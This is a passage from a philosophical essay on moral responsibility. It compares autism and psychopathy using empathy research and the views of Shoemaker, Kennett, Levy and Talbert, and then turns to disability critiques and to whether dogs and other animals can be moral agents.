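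The two conditions have little else in common. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate, how they experience sound and touch, and how much they depend on routine. It has no special connection with dishonesty or cruelty, and many autistic people reject the claim that they lack empathy. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that the difficulty is mutual. Non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people, he said, but researchers had blamed the misunderstanding entirely on autistic people. He called this the "double empathy problem". Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, quotes a similar point from Jim Sinclair's 1993 open letter to the parents of autistic children. Sinclair wrote that a child who does not respond as they expect may be quite able to relate to them, but does not share their system of signals.

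Experiments give Milton partial support. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a 2025 repeat with 311 people, mixed chains did as well as the others. In both experiments autistic people passed on a story as well as non-autistic people did, although that is easier than working out how an unhappy colleague feels.

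### Reading feelings and being moved by them

Suppose Ines's father has just died. Two of her colleagues are Ruth, who is autistic, and Carl, who would score high on a test for psychopathy. Ruth does not notice that anything is wrong until Ines tells her. Ruth is then upset, asks what would help, and brings Ines supper every Thursday for two months. Carl notices on the first morning. He guesses that Ines will be too tired to chase a debt, so he borrows £500 from her and never pays it back.

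Ruth is slow at cognitive empathy but has plenty of affective empathy. Carl reads Ines easily but is not moved by what he reads. Psychologists have often used this contrast to tell autism and psychopathy apart.

About half of autistic people have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that weaker brain responses to a loved one's pain were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself. So psychologists may have attributed to autism a difficulty with empathy that many autistic people do not have.

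It is also unclear whether psychopaths cannot share other people's feelings or can but usually don't. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Brain regions that are active when a person touches something or feels pain responded less in the offenders than in a comparison group. But when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels, and the sample was small. Still, if the finding is right, some psychopaths have more capacity to share feelings than their behaviour suggests.

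### Conscience without ready sympathy

David Hume thought that moral concern grows out of sympathy, by which other people's feelings spread to us. If he was right, people who have trouble picking up others' feelings should have trouble being moral. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people are a counterexample. She accepted the view, common at the time, that they have serious difficulties with empathy. Yet many of them are conscientious. They work out by explicit reasoning what they owe to others, and they may keep to it more strictly than other people do. Kennett concluded that moral agency rests on a concern for reasons, which involves wanting to know whether there is good reason for what one does and treating other people's interests as a source of such reasons.

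This is close to Kant's picture, and it explains why Kennett thought lack of empathy was the wrong diagnosis of psychopathy. Psychopaths are often as careless about their own future as they are about other people. On Kennett's account, a psychopath who spends the rent money on a whim and forgets it by evening has little concern for reasons of any kind, including reasons of self-interest.

Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008). She agreed that autistic people are moral agents but doubted that respect for reason could move anyone by itself. She thought that caring about reasons depends on emotion. She described three kinds of concern from which human morality grows: for the wellbeing of others, for one's place in a social group, and for order and meaning in the world. She suggested that the concern for order is dominant in many autistic people, who find rules reassuring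 and are distressed when people break them. Their moral agency would then be a distinct human variety, but still driven by feeling, as other people's is.

A wish for order cannot be the whole explanation, because a railway timetable is orderly, yet nobody thinks a passenger does wrong by taking a later train. Ruth's suppers suggest a way to tell the two accounts apart. If she was moved by the rule that Thursday is the day for supper, she would find it hard to stop when Ines was better and said so. If she stops willingly, she was responding to what Ines needed. McGeer could accept this and say that Ruth also has the first kind of concern, which would make McGeer's account more plausible but autism less distinctive.

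Milton's point causes more trouble for Kennett. Ruth does get upset when she hears about the death, and many autistic people describe feeling other people's distress intensely. Autistic people are therefore poor evidence that a person can be moral without being moved by others, but they do show that a moral agent need not be quick at reading faces and moods. Ruth needed Ines to tell her, but after that she behaved better than most of the office.

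### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Perhaps Carl does not properly understand that taking advantage of Ines is wrong. The best-known evidence for this comes from a test that psychologists designed for children. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Conventional rules, like the one against talking, depend on someone's authority, while children usually defend moral rules, like the one against hitting, by pointing to the person who gets hurt.

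In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The patients were held under a legal category called Psychopathic Disorder, as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes, so the comparison group was not typical of the public. The psychopaths did not reliably separate the two kinds of rule, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair thought that without empathy they could not see suffering as a special reason not to do something, and so saw all rules as alike.

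But the psychopaths mistakenly said that even talking in class was wrong whatever the teacher allowed. This was surprising, because if they saw all rules as mere conventions, they should have said that hitting was fine with the teacher's permission. Blair thought these men wanted to be released and were trying to look reformed. Others have replied that they may have seen every rule as a moral one.

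Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to remove the incentive to look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to sort the list. Anyone who condemned every act would get half the answers wrong. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but their intelligence did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

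Levy thinks the later study tested something different from Blair's. Blair asked patients what they themselves thought, but the prisoners had to say what most people would think. An anthropologist can describe a society's morality accurately without believing any of it. The prisoners were also told that exactly half the acts belonged in each group, which made the task easier, and those who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse. Levy suspects that many psychopaths have learned how others use the word "wrong" without believing that the acts it describes are wrong. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction about what they would say if they had no reason to impress anyone.

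*Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010) compared 115 young male offenders. Under normal rules, those with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional transgressions as well as the rest did, but they tended to see both as more permissible and so seemed to object to them less.

Tests of moral thinking other than Blair's task show small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies that used such tests, with 4,376 participants. Some asked people whether they would kill one person to save several, and others asked them to rank reasons for acting one way or another in a dilemma. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .14, which means that psychopathy was associated with about 2 per cent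 of the variation in answers. The correlation was .16 for the life-and-death dilemmas and .10 for moral reasoning, but the moral reasoning figure was too uncertain to rule out no relationship. Published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones .03.

Even .14 may be an overestimate of how much psychopaths misunderstand, because in the dilemmas the researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the psychopathic answer, and many moral philosophers would give the same answer. But it may also be an underestimate, because only about 400 of the participants were offenders or psychiatric patients. Most of the others were students and members of the public who had answered questionnaires about themselves, and few of them can have been the extreme psychopaths philosophers have in mind. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between types of sample, but warn that they had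 too few studies to be confident of such comparisons.

They also looked at six studies that asked people which considerations matter to them when they judge an action. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and to fairness (−.17). *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated knowledge from personal standards by asking some American participants what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Psychopathy seemed to affect both answers. So Carl may have a slightly unusual idea of what other people condemn, but more likely he knows they would condemn him for not repaying the loan and gives Ines's loss very little weight.

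### The case for exemption

Shoemaker set out an argument for exempting psychopaths in a 2007 article and developed it in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). It starts from what angry people demand of those they are angry with. Ines wants Carl to see the loan from her side and to treat what it did to her as a reason that should have stopped him. Shoemaker thinks empathy enables people to see such reasons, so it is unfair to make this demand of someone who has no capacity for empathy, even if they know the rules. Ruth easily meets his condition, because she took Ines's trouble as a reason as soon as she knew about it.

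Shoemaker now limits the verdict to people at the far end of the psychopathic range. When someone screams at them to stop because it hurts, that pain matters no more to them than the width of a smudge on a windscreen. He believes this is because they cannot see even their own pursuits as worthwhile, which is also why they are so reckless with their own lives. Carl, who made a careful plan to gain £500, may not be that extreme.

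Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* (2021), offers a similar argument in three steps:

1. Someone who cannot see that a fact counts as a reason is not responsible for ignoring it.
2. Psychopaths cannot see what other people need or care about as a reason for doing anything.
3. So psychopaths are not responsible when they ignore what other people need or care about.

Baxter compares psychopaths with a man who, in a paranoid delusion, attacks a stranger he takes for a hostile alien. We excuse that man because he cannot respond to his real reason for leaving the stranger alone. Psychopaths have the facts right, and Baxter accepts that unconcern alone is not an excuse. But he thinks their emotional deficits leave them unable to see other people as valuable, much as someone who sees only in black and white cannot see red. He doesn't rely on Blair's experiments, which he considers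 too weak to support the argument.

Baxter's argument does not excuse everything a psychopath does. One who forgets to lock his own front door, for example, has ignored a reason that he can recognise. The argument does conflict with the law, which generally refuses to treat psychopathy as grounds for an insanity defence. Courts may even give a psychopath a longer sentence because he shows no remorse.

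The second step is hard to establish. Ordinary selfish people also ignore others' interests, though Baxter says that, unlike psychopaths, they could perhaps be persuaded to change. But Meffert's offenders responded more normally when asked to try, which suggests that some psychopaths could recognise these reasons with help. The finding does not refute Baxter, because getting a man to attend to a film for a few minutes is much easier than getting him to care about his victims. It does mean that nobody should infer from the crimes alone that an offender is unable to recognise these reasons.

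Levy argues for much less blame instead of a complete exemption. He thinks the blame an act deserves depends partly on what the agent intended, and that some psychopaths cannot intend harm to a *person* as such. They have trouble imagining themselves in the past and the future, and Levy believes that without this ability they cannot understand what is special about a being with a life to lead. On his view, their cruelty expresses at most what ours would if we hurt an animal that was not a person. This does not seem to fit Carl, whose plan depended on predicting how Ines would feel a few weeks later. It may fit more impulsive offenders better.

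### Knowing a reason and being moved by it

In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) thinks that Shoemaker fails to distinguish being blind to a moral reason from being unmoved by it. If Carl's only deficit is that he does not *feel* what Ines feels, he can still understand that the loan will make her miserable and that other people count this as a reason against it. His lack of feeling explains why the reason doesn't move him, but not how he could be blind to it, which is what Shoemaker needs if Carl is to escape blame. Blame would be too easy to avoid if a person only had to be unmoved by reasons he knew about.

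Shoemaker could say that to recognise a reason just is to be moved by it to some degree. Carl would then fail to recognise the reason even though he could recite it. Finlay replies that this does not fit how psychopaths answer in experiments such as Blair's. They say that acts are wrong because of "the rules", but their behaviour shows that they give the rules no weight, so they must be trying to report what normal people think. If they understood normal people's feelings, they should be good at this, but Blair's patients were not. Finlay concludes that psychopaths also have a deficit in *understanding* emotions, and notes that psychologists have found them poor at some tests of recognising emotion.

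If the later findings of Aharoni and colleagues are right, psychopaths report other people's moral views fairly well, so there is less need to suppose that they misunderstand other people's feelings. Shoemaker can then say that psychopaths merely lack feeling, but he still has to explain why people who know a reason should be excused because it doesn't move them.

Shoemaker's best answer may be an example from his 2011 paper on the three kinds of responsibility. He imagines aliens who come to live with us and share our morality, except that they also think it wrong to walk on grass because of what this does to the grass. We can learn the rule and predict when they will be angry, but we cannot see a bent blade of grass as a reason to stay on the path. If the aliens resented us for having a picnic, we would think it unfair. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths relate to people as we relate to the grass.

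Carl has more to reason from than the picnickers do. He knows what it is to want something and to lose it, and Ines can tell him what the money meant to her. If he is furious when someone cheats him, he already treats being cheated as a reason for complaint, and he need only see that Ines is in the same position. Shoemaker tries to block this reply by claiming that extreme psychopaths do not value even their own pursuits. That would work for a person who did not mind what happened to himself, but it is doubtful that many psychopaths are like that.

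Matthew Talbert argued in papers of 2008 and 2012 that psychopaths can be blameworthy even if they cannot grasp moral reasons, so he does not think that blame depends on the outcome of this dispute. A psychopath judges what counts for and against doing something, and when he knowingly hurts someone for a trivial gain, he treats her suffering as if it did not matter. This is contempt, and she has reason to resent it whatever caused it. A tiger that attacks her expresses no such judgement. By this test Carl is to blame, because he considered how Ines would feel and used it against her.

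Finlay reaches a similar view of moral blame with a different argument. He suggests that someone is blameworthy if he acts wrongly on purpose, knows the facts that make the act wrong and has no false belief that would excuse him, because his act then comes from a bad character. But it may be unjust to punish people for what they could never have avoided, and psychopaths seem to respond poorly even to threats against themselves. So Finlay sketches the view that psychopaths may be morally but not criminally responsible. Shoemaker had proposed the reverse, since someone who cannot see moral reasons may still recognize a reason to avoid prison.

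Some of this disagreement is about what the angry person wants. If Ines wants Carl to understand and make amends, she may be asking for something he cannot give. If she is protesting that nobody may treat her like this, and telling her friends not to lend him money, her protest and warning still make sense despite his incapacity, though it gives her a reason not to expect an apology.

### Robert Harris

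*Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (Gary Watson, 1987) discusses the murderer Robert Harris. In San Diego in 1978, Harris and his younger brother Daniel stole a car from two teenage boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys and afterwards calmly ate the hamburgers they had bought. He joked that he and Daniel should dress up as police officers and break the news to the parents. Even the other prisoners on death row despised him.

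Harris is a problem for the view that blame is a message. If it makes sense to address the message only to people who can take it in, someone may become so indifferent to others that he is beyond blame. Watson found it hard to accept that extreme evil could excuse a person in this way.

Watson then describes how Harris grew up. His parents beat and rejected him, and other inmates raped him in youth detention. His sister remembered him as a sensitive little boy who wanted affection. Most readers who learn this now pity Harris but are still horrified by what he did. Watson says that our sympathy for the boy conflicts with our "outrage toward the man he is". He adds that we might have become as vile ourselves if we had been through the same things.

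That thought is about luck and does not show that Harris was incapable of knowing better. His joke about the parents is only a joke to someone who knows that the news would devastate them, so he plainly had cognitive empathy. Daniel had grown up in the same family, and the newspaper report that Watson used describes him feeling sick while his brother ate. Daniel's reaction does not prove that Robert could have felt the same, because a childhood like Robert's can leave one brother with feelings that the other has lost. Similarly, the one late seminarian who helped did not prove that the other nine could have.

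Shoemaker thinks the mixed reaction makes sense. Sympathy and outrage respond to different things, and a person can warrant both. Learning how Harris became what he was lets us see him as a damaged human being instead of a monster, and shows that he is less accountable than he seemed. It is less obvious that the outrage should weaken. Talbert would say that Harris's contempt for the two boys was just as real even though it had a cause. Those who think we should blame him less must show that his childhood impaired his abilities, not just that it explains his character, since every character has some explanation.

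### What exemption costs

Strawson thought it civilised to suspend resentment toward people who are incapable of ordinary relationships. Shoemaker argues that this can seriously harm them. Strawson tied accountability so closely to relationships that whoever loses one loses the other, so people who are exempted lose the warmth and involvement that others take for granted. They also lose recognition, because demanding regard from someone means accepting that they may demand it from you.

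Shoemaker draws on the philosopher Jonathan Glover's conversations with violent patients at Broadmoor, an English high-security hospital. The patients had been diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, and many described childhoods full of abuse, humiliation and disrespect. If lack of recognition helps to produce such people, refusing them recognition in adulthood may make them worse.

Exempting Ruth would do a subtler kind of harm. Suppose that before she knew about the death, she remarked over lunch that funerals are a waste of money. If Ines decided that Ruth can't help it and said nothing, Ruth would never learn that she had hurt a friend, and Ines would be managing her instead of arguing with her. If Ines says that the remark hurt, Ruth can explain that she did not know, and she will probably apologise. This response holds Ruth answerable for how she treats her friends but allows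 her an excuse on this occasion.

Shoemaker considers a remedy from disability studies. On the social model of disability, people are disabled by the way others have arranged things, as a flight of steps disables someone in a wheelchair. He thinks the model works well for autism. Many autistic people value calm, personal space and familiar surroundings, as plenty of other people do, and they act on these values in their own ways. On this view, everyone else should learn to recognise those ways and stop assuming that autistic people are not accountable.

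The remedy does not work for everyone. Shoemaker imagines a woman with schizophrenia who tries to kill a man because of an inserted thought that he is the devil. If we treated the thought as her own and held her accountable for acting on it, we would have to thank her for trying to save us. If we said instead that she should have known better, we would be blaming her for her illness. The social model also requires us to imagine the point of view of extreme psychopaths, which Shoemaker does not think we can do.

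Shoemaker therefore rejects Strawson's assumption that being accountable and being fit for relationships are the same thing. We can love people, enjoy their company and grieve with them without thinking that they are accountable for everything they do. This seems right, and families who live with dementia often manage it. But the distinction helps least with extreme psychopaths, the people Shoemaker is surest are exempt. On his view, we can keep an exempt person in our lives if we can identify with them, and he doubts that we can identify with extreme psychopaths. They would then be neither accountable nor fit for relationships, just as on Strawson's view. Shoemaker might answer that people who cannot value a relationship are not deprived by missing one.

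### Who sets the standard

Ciurria (2025), in *Disability and Moral Responsibility*, objects that most of these philosophers take a neurotypical adult as the model of a responsible agent and then ask how far everyone else falls short. A neurotypical adult is one whose mind works in the way that society treats as normal. This approach leaves a choice between resenting disabled people and pitying them. Ciurria thinks the two responses do similar damage, because resentment can lead to prison and pity to compulsory treatment, and neither treats disabled people as able to run their own lives. Ciurria is also suspicious of McGeer's idea of using blame to build up people's moral skills, and warns that companies and governments can easily turn talk of improving someone's agency into a reason for confining or "normalising" them.

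Ciurria discusses an example from August Gorman in which a woman with ADHD arrives late for dinner with a friend because she got distracted. The friend might resent her for not caring enough, or pity her because she cannot help it. Gorman suggests that neither response may be appropriate, because the expectation of punctuality was made for people with a different kind of attention, and that the two can simply start dinner.

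Ciurria also reports the philosopher Sofia Jeppsson's account of her own hallucinations. When demons seem to be chasing her, Jeppsson still decides whether to run, ring a friend or question her beliefs. She can think of herself as a faulty machine for a while, which may relieve her guilt, but she cannot keep it up because even doing nothing is a choice. Strawson described the objective attitude as something we take towards other people, and did not consider how it would feel to take it towards oneself every day.

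These are good objections to the way philosophers have used autism. It isn't obvious that a decent colleague must notice grief without anyone mentioning it. That expectation suits people who are good at noticing, and Ines could reasonably have told Ruth on the first day. But a norm can favour neurotypical people and still protect something that matters. If the friend with ADHD is late every week, the other person often waits alone in a restaurant. They might agree to meet at home instead, but only if each takes the other's complaint seriously.

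The objection is much weaker in Carl's case. A rule against exploiting grieving people does not favour one kind of mind over another, and autistic people have as much reason to want it as anyone. Ciurria writes mainly about disability, madness and addiction, and does not defend people who prey on others.

Ciurria goes further and questions whether responsibility should depend on individual capacities at all. In Kyle Whyte's account of Indigenous environmental thought, people have a duty to look after the places where salmon live, and they owe the salmon gratitude for food. Responsibility here belongs to the relationship and does not depend on whether the salmon can reason or empathise. This makes better sense of gratitude than of blame, since it is hard to see what people could blame the salmon for in a bad year.

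## Dogs at play: taking part in a practice without reflecting on it

Salmon do not hold anyone responsible, but dogs are a harder case because they seem to hold one another to rules. When two dogs play-fight, they chase, bite and knock each other over, yet the game seldom turns into a real fight. Marc Bekoff, a biologist who studies animal behaviour, has written about play in dogs, wolves and coyotes since the 1970s. He thinks the game stays friendly because the players follow rules and react when a player breaks them.

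### The rules of the game

A dog that wants to play usually bows, lowering its chest to the ground and keeping its hindquarters in the air. If the other dog is looking away, it barks or paws to get its attention first. It bows again during the game, especially when the play gets rough, which seems to reassure its partner that the biting isn't serious. Strong dogs bite less hard than they could, which ethologists call self-handicapping. They may also roll on to their backs and let a weaker dog get on top, a move known as role reversal. Rolling over would be reckless unless the dog expected its partner to hold back too.

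Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce sum up the rules as "Ask first, be honest and follow the rules, and admit you're wrong". The last rule is based on scenes like one Bekoff describes, in which a dog named Jethro bites another, Zeke, too hard and Zeke stops playing. Jethro bows, and the game resumes. Bekoff says that Jethro is apologising and asking for forgiveness. Dogs avoid or chase off those that invite them to play and then attack, but they tolerate much more from puppies.

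The behaviour is well documented, but its meaning is less certain. Byosiere, Espinosa and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Function of Play Bows in Dog and Wolf Puppies*, found that young dogs, like adult dogs in an earlier study, mostly bow after a brief pause, and that a burst of very active play follows. So a bow may be an invitation to resume play rather than an apology. Jethro's bow fits either reading, because Zeke had already stopped. Bows after hard bites that did not interrupt the game would be stronger evidence of apology.

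### Unequal rewards

If dogs had a sense of fairness, it would be easier to believe that they care about the rules as such. In 2009 Friederike Range and colleagues tested pairs of dogs from the same household. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes, the dogs sat side by side while an experimenter asked each in turn for its paw, then gave out bread, sausage or nothing from a bowl equally distant from both dogs. According to *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion in Dogs*, dogs that got nothing while their partner got food stopped giving their paw. Dogs that got nothing when they were alone kept going, so the lack of food did not fully explain the refusals. But dogs did not refuse when they got bread and their partner got sausage.

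*Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter* (2016) replicated these findings, but *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms* (2023) casts doubt on what they mean. It points out that when a dog was tested alone, the experimenter still moved food about in front of it, which may have kept its hopes up. When the experimenters put the food into a box instead of giving it to another dog, the dogs that had reacted to unequal treatment gave up just as readily, so they may have been responding to food they could not get rather than to unfairness.

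Even the original result would show only that dogs object to getting less than others, which a very selfish person also does. If a refusal is a complaint, it also matters whom it is aimed at. Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017), in *What Are the Ingredients for an Inequity Paradigm?*, noted that animals in such experiments might be reacting to the partner or to the person handing out the food.

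### The guilty look

Many owners are sure that a dog knows when it has done wrong, because it cowers, looks away or slinks off. Alexandra Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"*, tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had a chance to eat the treat and what the returning owner believed had happened, so some owners scolded dogs that had obeyed. She filmed the dogs and counted the behaviours that their owners regarded as signs of guilt.

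Dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than dogs that had not. Scolding made dogs look guiltier, especially those that had obeyed. According to Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion*, ethologists usually interpret such displays as submission or fear and think that social animals use them to defuse conflict.

The experiment shows that owners cannot read guilt from the look, though the sample of fourteen dogs is small and the result does not rule out that dogs sometimes feel guilt. It also reveals a difference between dogs and Ben, the boy who read his sister's diary aloud. Ben can object when blame is unfair, which is one sign that he understands it. When Horowitz's obedient dogs were blamed unfairly, they looked the guiltiest of all the dogs instead of objecting.

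Dogs are an awkward case for Gogoshin's later definition, on which responsible agents are those susceptible to praise and blame. Dogs are very susceptible to both. In a study by Peter Cook and colleagues, 13 of 15 dogs enjoyed praise at least as much as food. If susceptibility were enough, a dog that cowers at a raised voice would count as responsible, even though it cowers whether or not it has done anything wrong.

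### Behdadi's argument from practice

None of this settles what dogs do with one another. Dorna Behdadi (2021), in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, argues that philosophers have approached the question from the wrong end. They list the mental capacities that a moral agent needs and then find that animals lack them. Behdadi follows Strawson and asks instead who takes part in a *moral responsibility practice*. This is the whole pattern by which members of a group expect things of one another, react to failures, accept excuses and exempt those who are not up to it. The argument has five steps:

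1. Anyone who takes part in a moral responsibility practice is a moral agent.
2. Taking part requires recognising the group's norms and coming to care about them. It also requires reacting when others break them, and responding intelligibly when others react to you.
3. Dogs and some other canids do all this when they play.
4. So some canids take part in a moral responsibility practice.
5. So some canids are moral agents.

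For step 3, Behdadi treats Zeke's stopping as a reproach and Jethro's bow as an excuse or apology. Dogs' avoidance of cheats resembles blame, and their patience with puppies resembles the way we exempt small children. To the objection that dogs cannot give reasons, Behdadi replies that people often do so without words. If someone shoves me in a cafeteria queue, I say "ouch" and glare. He looks surprised and raises his open hands, and I understand that it was an accident.

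The parallels might still be superficial, so Behdadi adds what she calls the Function Argument. Humans and wolves both live in groups, cooperate and have to control conflict. Behdadi thinks that play rules and human blame solve this problem by similar means, because both species come to want to follow the norms for their own sake. If dogs held back only from fear of retaliation, a large dog would have no reason to be gentle with a small one, yet play rarely turns violent even when the players differ greatly in size or age.

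That last point rules out fear as the whole explanation, but not fun. A large dog that hurts a small one loses its playmate, so a dog that only wants the game to continue has reason enough to be gentle. The similarity of function is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Birds and bees both fly, but their wings are built differently, and evolution may likewise have given dogs and humans different ways of keeping the peace.

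The practice Strawson describes also includes indignation. Behdadi mentions dogs that approach the victim of a fight in a friendly way, apparently to console it, but consoling a victim does not hold the attacker to account. The evidence that dogs judge how others are treated is also mixed. One study, reported in PsyPost's *Pet dogs fail to favor generous people over selfish ones in tests*, found that dogs did not prefer the generous people among those they had watched or dealt with.

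Behdadi also raises a deeper objection to step 1. Joining in a practice may not be enough, because people may deserve praise or blame only if their acts come from the right kind of process, such as a choice made freely and with understanding. In that case canid play would be no more than a well-regulated game. Behdadi answers that a practice can be justified by what it does, for example by turning young animals into competent members of the group. Behdadi also argues that the demanding standard is open to question, since humans too judge and act largely without conscious reasoning and are often wrong about their own motives. Behdadi allows that reasonable people may still disagree.

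The reply about human motives is only partly convincing. The seminarians and Milgram's volunteers often acted without thinking, but afterwards they could ask themselves whether they had done right. Jennifer Herdt makes a related point about anger. Other social animals react to broken expectations much as we do, but humans sometimes go on to ask whether their anger is justified. Zeke can forgive Jethro, but as far as anyone knows he cannot wonder whether he was too quick to take offence. Step 2 also lists abilities, such as coming to care about norms, so Behdadi has not really done without capacities. The approach asks for social abilities in place of reflective ones, which is a real change, but it leaves the question of whether dogs have them. (*Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi's dissertation, applies the same approach to AI systems, which may find some of these abilities easier to display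 than to have.)

### Moral motives without responsibility

Mark Rowlands thinks that animals can be moral without being responsible. In his best-known example, a vehicle hit a dog on a busy highway in Chile and left it unconscious in the road. Another dog made its way through the traffic and dragged it to safety. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, a debate with the philosopher Tom Sorell, Rowlands agrees that moral behaviour means acting for certain kinds of reason, and says that some animals do so.

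Rowlands's 2012 book *Can Animals Be Moral?* explains how this could be true of a dog that has no moral concepts. The dog's concern for the injured dog is an emotion that is fitting only if the injured dog's situation really is bad. So the rescuer is sensitive to something bad and acts because of it, without ever thinking "this is bad". Rowlands calls such an animal a *moral subject*. A moral *agent* also understands what it is doing, what is likely to follow and how to evaluate that. He thinks animals understand too little of this to be called agents.

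Many philosophers object that a motive can be moral only if its owner can step back, examine it and so control it. Rowlands replies that this raises the same problem again, because one can ask what gives the animal, or the person, control over the thoughts used to examine the motive. Schrynemakers (2022) answers differently in *Animal Morality*, arguing that animals have some control because they select among competing motives unconsciously. She thinks they still do not deserve praise or blame, because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons.

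The highway rescue is a single anecdote, and the film does not show what moved the dog. Experiments provide slightly better evidence. In 1964, Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Most of the monkeys stopped using it, and two went without food, one for five days and the other for twelve. They did better than most of Milgram's volunteers, although the monkeys had no experimenter telling them to continue. Still, a monkey might hold back because the other's screams are unpleasant to hear. Rowlands would count that as a moral reason if the monkey's distress is about the other's pain, but the experiment does not show whether it is.

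In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Rebecca Ring (2015) argues that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy. She sees autonomy as an ideal that some humans can aim at. Responsibility, on her view, depends on what an individual can understand and choose, and on the social norms it lives by, such as norms about harm and sharing, rather than on reaching that ideal. Ring therefore accepts that some animals are responsible. But she holds that Rowlands's moral subjects merely respond to moral reasons, and do not act *for* them, unless they take part in a practice with norms.

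The charge is fair if Rowlands's "understanding" means grasping the principles behind one's judgements, since plenty of responsible adults cannot do that. It is less fair if he only means knowing that biting hurts and that this is a reason not to bite. That is much less demanding than Kant's ideal and roughly what Wallace asks of anyone we hold to account. Ring's alternative also faces Behdadi's problem, because we still need to know whether animals follow norms or simply have stable habits.

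### Delon's dilemma

Nicolas Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, thinks that Rowlands's middle category is unstable. Many philosophers tie responsibility to quality of will. On Nomy Arpaly's version, goodwill means responding to what in fact makes an act right, whether or not one thinks of it as right. That is why Huckleberry Finn's help for Jim counts as goodwill. But this is very close to what Rowlands says about the dog on the highway. So Rowlands has two options, which Delon calls the horns of a dilemma:

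- **Liberal:** the dog acted for a moral reason, so it showed goodwill and is responsible for what it did.
- **Conservative:** the dog is not responsible, so it did not act for a moral reason in the full sense, and being a moral subject amounts to less than Rowlands thought.

Arpaly would take the conservative option, because she doubts that a dog can grasp things like respect for persons. *In praise of animals* (2023) takes the liberal one. Its main example is Scarlett, a cat that rescued her kittens from a fire. The paper argues that Scarlett was praiseworthy, but that whether anyone should praise her is a separate question. It also compares her with a rescue robot, whose reasons would belong to the people who control or program it.

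Delon notes that the dilemma depends on the quality-of-will theory. Rowlands could escape it by adopting a theory like Wallace's, on which good motives are not enough for responsibility. Delon objects that Rowlands never defends such a theory, so his distinction between subjects and agents is unsupported, though it might still be defensible.

Delon also worries about what would happen if people accepted that animals are responsible. Writers on animal morality often discuss animals that help. But chimpanzees sometimes kill infant chimpanzees, and if animals deserve praise for kindness, they may also deserve blame for cruelty. Jared Piazza and colleagues found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, however intelligent or sentient those animals are. Farmers who already regard wolves and coyotes as a nuisance might treat them worse if they also thought the animals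 wicked.

One response is that animals are responsible only to a small degree. Delon finds this inadequate because people are bad at matching blame to degrees of responsibility, as we see with children and people with addictions. He prefers to say that an act can be attributable to a dog without the dog being accountable to us. We could call the dog brave or callous, but anger at it would be inappropriate.

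Watson denied that even attributability applies to animals, because he thought that judging someone's character morally presupposes an ability to adopt ends, which he did not think animals had. Delon answers that if Rowlands is right about moral emotions, some animals do have the relevant abilities. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not quite escape the conservative horn. People also admire a horse for being steady in traffic, and nobody thinks that is a moral judgement. To show that calling a dog brave is different, Delon needs to say more about what makes the dog's concern moral. He does mention the alternative, that animals may follow norms and have admirable qualities without being moral.

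### Against a line

Virginie Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, rejects the shared assumption that moral agency has a threshold. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds that moral agents must be able to reflect on their motives and govern themselves accordingly. Simoneau-Gilbert objects that, by this standard, a five-year-old who looks after her classmates is not acting morally, which is hard to believe. If a looser standard includes older children, then there are degrees of agency even above the threshold. If a stricter one includes only adults, its defenders must say when in adulthood people become moral agents. Rowlands has the same trouble saying when a child's understanding becomes enough.

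Simoneau-Gilbert concludes that moral agency comes in degrees and consists of several capacities, some of which animals have. The most basic is *emotional contagion*, or catching another's feelings. An animal that suffers because another is suffering has some access to the fact that suffering is bad. If it can also recognise when someone causes suffering on purpose, it has some access to what makes this wrong, and may get angry about it. She doubts that such anger is just frustration, because social animals often make up after a fight, whereas people don't try to make peace with a jammed printer. Two chimpanzees at a sanctuary in the United States, Gordo and Willy B, tried to bite each other's fingers off one day and reconciled the next morning.

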